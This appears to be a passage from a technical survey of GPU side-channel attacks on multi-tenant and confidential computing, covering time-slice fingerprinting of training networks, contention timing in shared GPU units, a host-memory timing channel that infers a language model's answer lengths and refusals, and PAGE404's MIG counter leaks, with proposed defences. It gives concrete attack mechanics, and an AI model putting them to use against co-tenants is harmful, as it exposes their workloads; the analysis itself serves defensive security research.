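NVIDIA's current documentation describes no way for two confidential guests to share one GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur list single-GPU and multiple-GPU modes for the Hopper and Blackwell generations. The single-GPU mode gives a guest one whole GPU. The multiple-GPU mode gives one guest all eight GPUs in a server on Hopper, and up to eight on Blackwell. They add in a footnote that virtual machines do not share the GPUs. They do not list MIG or virtual GPUs, and NVIDIA's *Platform Support*, written for the early-access version of Confidential Containers, lists virtual GPUs as unsupported.

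NVIDIA may once have planned to let several tenants share one confidential GPU. In the forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user recalls a figure showing this in NVIDIA's first white paper on the subject and asks whether it is possible. A respondent who had not tried it replies that the proposed design relied on MIG and that the hardware might support it. Nobody in the thread gives a working configuration.

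Assigning a GPU to a single guest removes the observer that Liu and colleagues studied, but other guests may still share the server. The 580 driver series adds support for several confidential guests on one machine, each with its own GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. For Confidential Containers, however, NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists a requirement that all the GPUs on a host go to one virtual machine. When guests have separate GPUs in one server, one guest can observe another only by timing the hardware that their GPUs share.

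Whoever runs the guest decides who can share the GPU. A company that rents a confidential GPU and runs only its own model on it does not share it with untrusted tenants. But a provider may put several customers' containers into one confidential guest, since an H100 is expensive and one customer may not use its full capacity. Those customers are then protected from the host but not from each other.

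### Time slices

Closing every memory readout would not solve the problem for customers who share a guest in this way. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues identified networks during training from the length of each network's turns on the GPU.

Kim and colleagues found that when programs take turns on a GPU without MPS, a turn, or time slice, lasts at most about 2 milliseconds, and ends earlier if the program runs out of work. To measure the victim's turns, their spy launches a kernel that does nothing but count through an empty loop for 2.5 milliseconds. This is slightly too long for one turn, so the GPU has to interrupt the kernel, let the victim run, and then return to finish it. The time the kernel takes from start to finish, in milliseconds, is roughly

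$$t \approx 2.5 + s + 0.2$$

where $s$ is the length of the victim's turn and 0.2 is the cost of measuring. If the kernel takes 3.2 milliseconds, the victim ran for about 0.5.

The spy repeats this thousands of times and records the sequence. When the victim trained ResNets, most readings fell between 4.5 and 5.0 milliseconds, so the victim was using nearly all of each turn. VGG-13 produced a longer repeating pattern than VGG-11, which has two fewer layers, and adding batch normalisation to VGG-13 made the pattern longer still.

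Kim and colleagues tested 20 image networks from PyTorch: eight VGGs, eight ResNets and their variants, and four ShuffleNets. For each of three GeForce cards, the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090, they recorded every network in training and trained a separate LSTM classifier on the sequences.

The average F1 score was 94.4%, while guessing would be right 5% of the time. The score was 94.8% when the victim trained on the same images as the attacker and 94.0% when it trained on different ones, so the images made little difference. Kim and colleagues don't report tests with other batch sizes, which would change the amount of work in each training step and could affect the pattern more than the images did.

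Other programs on the GPU made the attack less reliable. On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues ran one, two or three copies of a background program alongside the victim. The classifier's F1 score averaged 73.7% across all the combinations. It averaged 85.9% when the same number of copies ran during training and the attack, and 67.7% when the numbers differed. The lowest score was 50.2%, when the attacker trained with one copy running and attacked with three.

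Kim and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use nvidia-smi to count the active processes and then pick a classifier trained under similar conditions. The nvidia-smi readouts would help with this attack, but they aren't its source of information.

The attack is fingerprinting, not model recovery as the paper calls it, because the classifier can only choose from its 20 networks. It does distinguish closely related networks, as the MIT classifier and EZClone did. The attack needs less access than either, since the spy uses only ordinary CUDA functions to time its own kernel.

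Sharing the GPU differently would stop the attack. Under MPS, CUDA programs run together instead of taking turns, so the pattern disappears between them, although Kim and colleagues could still time a graphics program such as a browser. They also recommend giving every program turns of equal length or each tenant a separate MIG instance. Tenants need separate instances because *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapted the timing method to two programs inside one instance on a datacentre A100. Even from a neighbouring instance, it could still read the whole board's power use.

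### Contention inside the GPU

In his 2026 master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *TEXAS*, Motta timed two parts of the GPU that programs share. One spy kernel fetches data through the texture units, which were originally built for drawing surfaces in 3D graphics. The other copies data from the GPU's main memory to a small on-chip memory, using a dedicated path that NVIDIA introduced with its Ampere generation. Each kernel times its own requests, which take longer when the victim puts load on the same memory hardware.

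Motta ran the two spy kernels separately, because they would disturb each other if they ran together. It recorded each one alongside the victim and gave both recordings to one classifier. The classifier first chose a category for the victim's program and then tried to narrow this down to a family and a specific model.

He tested 30 models on three GPUs, the RTX 3050, RTX 4070 and RTX 5070. The five categories were convolutional networks, transformers, recurrent networks (such as LSTMs), diffusion models (which generate images) and cryptocurrency mining. The F1 score for identifying the category was above 0.90 on every GPU. Most of this accuracy came from the texture units, which alone gave a score of about 0.93, compared with about 0.70 for the copying path.

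Scores for individual models varied much more. The classifier separated two kinds of recurrent network, GRU and LSTM, with an F1 score of 0.96. It scored 0.63 on three DenseNets that differ mainly in depth, and it could not separate the mining programs at all. It also tended to confuse diffusion models with transformers, which Motta attributes to the attention layers in both.

Motta then tried to go beyond a list of names by using the recordings to estimate how many convolutional layers and pooling layers (which shrink an image between convolutions) a convolutional network has. The estimates rose with the true number of layers but were widely scattered. They covered only networks represented in the training data and did not include layer sizes. Motta presents this small step towards reconstruction as a proof of concept.

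An attacker has to collect new training data for each GPU model, and the victim must run long enough to produce a usable recording. The classifier would probably mislabel a program from outside the five categories, because it has no way to reject one.

### Whether the timing attacks work in confidential mode

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Motta reports a test in confidential mode. All six of their GPUs are consumer cards, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists none of them for Confidential Containers. Motta also ran his victim and spy directly on the machine, without a virtual machine or container, and did not test MPS or MIG.

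Both attacks might still work between two programs in one confidential guest, because encrypting the path to the GPU does not stop programs from competing inside the GPU. Disabling the performance counters would not affect either attack, because neither uses them.

The time-slice attack relies on CUDA's event timer, which can return negative durations on a confidential B200, so it may need a different clock there. Kim and colleagues expect that an attacker who lost the event timer could find another way to measure time. Motta's kernels already use another clock, a cycle counter that any CUDA program can read from inside the GPU. He suggests restricting access to the counter as a defence, but notes that NVIDIA offers no setting for this.

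## Timing channels that respond to memory footprint (2026)

Tenants on separate GPUs in one server still share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) timed their own use of that memory and detected when a language model on another GPU was generating text. They also estimated how long its answers were and, for some models, whether it had refused a request. They did not try to identify the model or recover its layers.

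"Footprint" in the paper's title means the amount of host memory (the server's main memory) that the victim's data transfers touch, not the GPU memory that the victim holds. The two can differ greatly. A vLLM server that fills an 80 GB GPU with its cache may write almost nothing to host memory, while a model too large for its GPU may keep some weights in host memory and constantly transfer data to and from it.

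### Why touching more host pages slows the observer

A GPU can read and write host memory without the CPU copying each byte. It uses virtual addresses, which the IOMMU translates to physical ones using tables in host memory. The IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache. This cache can hold every translation needed while the victim's GPU keeps writing to the same few pages, but if the GPU writes to many different pages, the cache runs out of room and the IOMMU has to read the tables again. These extra reads go through the memory controller, the circuit that handles requests to main memory, where they compete with the observer's requests.

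The observer runs a kernel on its own GPU to read from its own buffer in host memory. Each read returns the address of the next one, so the GPU can't overlap them, and the kernel times them with the GPU's clock. On an idle workstation, a read took about 870 nanoseconds. The observer needs no special privileges, performance counters or access to the victim's data.

The main experiment used a workstation with two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, and the victim's GPU wrote to host memory at a fixed 4 GB/s. The observer's reads took about 80 nanoseconds longer when the victim spread its writes over a large region than when it reused a small one. The difference grew with the size of the region and levelled off near 24 MiB. That would be 6,144 pages of 4 KiB, but Song and colleagues could not confirm which page size the IOMMU was using.

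The rate of writing mattered too, but only when the region was large enough. Each extra GB/s added about 1 nanosecond to a read when the region was 8 MiB, and 3.8 nanoseconds when it was 128 MiB. The team summarises this as

$$\text{delay} \approx k \cdot \text{bandwidth} \cdot f(\text{host memory touched})$$

where $k$ is a constant and $f$ rises from near zero to a plateau.

### Translation, direction and memory controllers

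Three comparisons narrow down the cause:

| Victim's transfers | Change in the observer's read time |
|---|---|
| IOMMU translation on | +70 to +79 ns |
| IOMMU translation off | −0.5 ns |
| From GPU to host memory | +80 ns |
| From host memory to GPU | under 1 ns |
| Through the observer's memory controller | +336 ns |
| Through another memory controller | +0.3 ns |

The last two rows come from a server with two processors, each with its own memory controller, and the others come from the workstation. The delay returned when the team turned translation back on.

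The evidence that the victim and the observer must share a memory controller is strong, because the team got the same pattern when they moved the observer to the other processor. The evidence for table reads is less direct, because nobody measured them and turning translation off may also change other parts of the path to memory. The team could turn translation off only on the workstation, because they did not administer the other two machines. On a rented server, the delay peaked at a certain region size instead of levelling off, so the 24 MiB figure may apply only to the workstation.

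The method reveals little about layers, partly because of the direction of the transfers. When a language model keeps weights in host memory, it streams them to the GPU, and transfers in this direction caused almost no delay. The team measured about 8 GB/s of weights going to one victim's GPU and about 1 GB/s of activations and key-value data coming back. Only the returning data appeared to slow the observer's reads, by about 6 nanoseconds each. Detecting such a small change required combining readings over half a second, which would blur any differences between layers.

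Even the size of the region is hard to estimate. A classifier choosing among five sizes was right 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It confused the three largest sizes because the delay had levelled off.

### Output length and refusals

The observer estimates the length of an answer from how long its own reads stay slow. It uses one run of the model to learn how this time relates to the number of tokens, then applies the result to a new run. Song and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each ran with some of its weights in host memory.

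The main result is a rank correlation of 0.99 between the estimated and true answer lengths, where 1 means the estimates rank the answers in exactly the right order. The correlation ranged from 0.95 to 0.998 across the five models. In these tests, the team set the length of each answer in advance. When the model determined the length, up to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80.

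These correlations also leave out the runs in which the attack failed. For the three larger models, it worked in only six of nine new runs. In the others, the observer either missed more than half of the requests or split them into far too many pieces. The observer also merged requests that overlapped or came less than about a second apart, so a busy server would probably defeat the attack. The attack also needed host memory to be under load, so on an otherwise idle machine it worked only after the attacker added its own traffic.

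The observer can detect a refusal only if the model's refusals are shorter than its answers. The team reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on refusals and on answers) of 95.5% on the smallest Qwen model. Guessing would score 50%. On the 14-billion-parameter version, balanced accuracy was 65% and 82% in two runs, and the third run failed. The attack was unreliable on Llama. It didn't work on Mistral, which refused only 2 of 22 prompts and took about as long on the prompts it was expected to refuse as on the others.

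An observer can infer something from a refusal about what a neighbour's user asked, but nothing about the network's design. The time per token might help distinguish one known model from another, since larger models usually take longer. The team did not test this, and the observer would need some other way to learn how many tokens the model had produced.

### A production server below the detection floor

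The attack failed on a more typical production server. Song and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model in vLLM with LMCache, which moves parts of the key-value cache to host memory. They tried four workloads, including one that wrote to host memory at up to 8.47 GB/s. They scored detection by the probability that a reading taken while the model was active ranked above one taken while it was idle. The scores were between 0.495 and 0.497, and guessing would give 0.5.

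They attribute this to the server writing in bursts of about 16 milliseconds with little traffic in between, which keeps its average rate low. In a separate test with artificial traffic, they found no detectable delay below an average of about 2 GB/s. This limit depends on the machine, since the observer on the workstation could detect a model that wrote only about 1 GB/s.

A different server program, SGLang, did leak when it kept weights in host memory. It wrote about 6 GB/s almost continuously, and the rank correlation for answer length was 0.996. But SGLang and vLLM ran on different machines, so the comparison doesn't prove that bursts caused the difference. Operators who save GPU memory by keeping weights on the host are probably most at risk.

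### Footprint flattening and separate memory controllers

With footprint flattening, the victim touches the same large amount of host memory whatever it is doing. The team tested this on two artificial workloads that touched different amounts. An observer that had retrained its classifier under the defence told them apart with 96% accuracy without padding, 70% when the victim padded its use to 64 MiB, and 47% at 256 MiB, which is no better than guessing.

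This test does not show that flattening would hide answer lengths or refusals. The observer infers those from when the writing starts and stops, so to hide them the victim would also have to keep writing between requests. The team did not measure how much the extra traffic would slow a real server.

The other defence is to put tenants who don't trust each other on separate memory controllers. This reduced the delay from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds and doesn't require the victim to change its software. The test server had six GPUs but only two processors, so an operator could separate only two groups of tenants this way.

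### Whether the channel would reach a confidential guest

Song and colleagues tested the channel between processes, containers and user accounts. They report no test between virtual machines or with a confidential guest, so any conclusion about confidential guests must be inferred from how the channel works.

A confidential victim would probably be harder to detect. Its GPU writes encrypted data to a staging buffer rather than directly to the guest's own pages, and the team found no signal from ordinary transfers that passed through such a buffer, probably because the software reuses the same few pages. But the guest's CPU must decrypt the data and store it elsewhere, which also uses main memory. In one test, a CPU program slowed the observer's reads by up to 210 nanoseconds once its data no longer fitted in the processor's 82.5 MB cache. A confidential guest that moves a lot of data could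 therefore still be detectable.

The GPU probe would probably not work for an observer inside a confidential guest. The probe needs pinned host memory, which stays in place so that the GPU can read it directly. NVIDIA's release notes for confidential computing on Hopper list CUDA functions as unsupported if they use pinned host memory. According to a reply in the forum thread *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, the driver instead moves data in such memory through the staging buffer. After the first read, the probe would probably be timing a copy in GPU memory.

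The observer could still time main memory from the CPU. This method detected a GPU's writes with a score of 0.93, so a confidential neighbour or the host might not need a GPU to watch another guest.

Trusted I/O could again make the victim easier to detect, because its GPU would bypass the staging buffer and could write to many pages.

### PAGE404: access counters shared between MIG partitions

MIG partitions on one GPU have separate memory, but on at least one NVIDIA product they share the hardware that determines when data moves into it. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) studied the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm-based CPU so closely that the GPU can read ordinary host memory directly. To speed up repeated access, the GPU counts its reads of host memory. When a count reaches 256, the GPU notifies the driver, which moves a 64 KB page into GPU memory.

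The GPU has 256 of these access counters, in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 MB of host memory. When a set is full and a program reads from a new range, the GPU reassigns one of the counters, usually the least recently used, and loses its count.

A spy can exploit this by reading one of its own pages almost 256 times, waiting, and then making the last few reads. If the page then moves to GPU memory, its counter is intact; if it doesn't, another program has probably taken the counter. The leak also depends on how much host memory the victim touches, because a victim that reads more 2 MB ranges displaces more counters. The 256 counters together cover 512 MB.

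Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the counters to identify ten small benchmark programs, but first had to change the programs to use ordinary host memory. This spy would observe little from a neural network that keeps all its tensors in GPU memory, as PyTorch normally does.

### Timing the shared driver

A second leak comes from the driver, which all the GH200's MIG partitions share. If the victim is allocating or freeing memory, launching kernels or causing page faults, the driver may take longer to move the spy's page. The spy measures the delay by counting how many reads it can make before the page moves. On an idle machine, the count is normally 20 to 30.

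The record of these delays resembles an allocation trace without the sizes. It shows when the driver was busy, but doesn't distinguish memory requests from kernel launches and other work.

The researchers ran the spy and the victim in separate containers, each with its own MIG partition, and recorded 100 traces of most workloads. The table gives the best F1 score for each group:

| Victim's workload | Number of candidates | Source of the leak | F1 score |
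|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark programs using host memory | 10 | Access counters | 94.5% |
| NVIDIA's sample CUDA programs | 25 | Driver delay | 93.6% |
| Language models | 20 | Driver delay | 93.7% |
| CPU benchmarks | 25 | Driver delay | 89.0% |

The CPU benchmarks did not use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute this leak to a lock on a process's memory map, which the driver must acquire before moving a page. But Linux gives each process its own lock, so the lock doesn't fully explain how a victim in another process delays the spy.

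The language models were small; the largest had about 3 billion parameters. They included four same-family pairs, such as the 410-million- and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia. If the classifier had recognised each family but guessed between the two versions, it would have mislabelled about 20% of the traces. Its error was about 6%, so it must have told most of the versions apart.

This attack is still fingerprinting. In a harder test, a classifier trained on one cloud provider's GH200 and tested on another's reached 72% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. It relied on the burst of activity as a model loads, so a spy program that started after the victim's server was running would miss the main evidence.

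The researchers also estimated how many tokens Gemma 3 1B had processed, with an average error of 4.6. The abstract describes this as estimating prompt length, but the prompts had only 8 to 18 tokens while the answers had 9 to 128, so most of the variation came from the answers. The researchers looked for the pattern the program produced when it shut down, which a server that keeps running after each answer wouldn't produce.

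### NVIDIA's response and possible fixes

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue. It described the leakage as coarse and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks don't require tenants to share NVLink. Their experiments support this, because the spy exploited shared counters and a shared driver.

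Calling the leak "coarse" is fair if the secret is a network's layer sizes, which none of the experiments recovered, but that is less reassuring for a tenant who wants to hide which model it runs. The researchers also propose a finer attack, in which a spy gets a page in the same 2 MB range as the victim's data and counts the victim's accesses to that range to within 5%. They don't report using this attack to recover a network.

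They suggest giving each MIG partition its own counters and separating the driver's work for different tenants. Virtual GPUs would give each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA doesn't support them on Arm processors. Separate drivers may not be enough anyway. According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, a 2026 attack called MIGraine uses page faults to observe other MIG partitions even when each belongs to a separate virtual GPU.

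NVIDIA's *Unified Virtual Memory (UVM)* states that unified memory, which lets the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses, is off by default on platforms that support virtual GPUs. That setting would probably stop a spy from timing page moves in its own virtual machine.

### PAGE404 and confidential guests

Nazaraliyev and colleagues did not test a confidential guest either. Judging by how the leaks work, a tenant in another guest should not be able to use either one, because it would not share the GPU or the driver with the victim.

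Two programs inside the same confidential guest would still share a driver. The access counters would probably be of little use to a spy there, because they count direct reads of host memory, which Hopper's confidential mode does not allow. But unified memory still works. According to a reply in the forum thread *UVM in confidential computing mode*, the driver encrypts and decrypts the pages it moves, and doing this on the CPU causes some slowdown. *LÆGIS* (Yang and Jog, 2026) describes page faults as the trigger for these moves. A spy might therefore be able to detect when the driver is busy with another program's requests by timing its own page faults.
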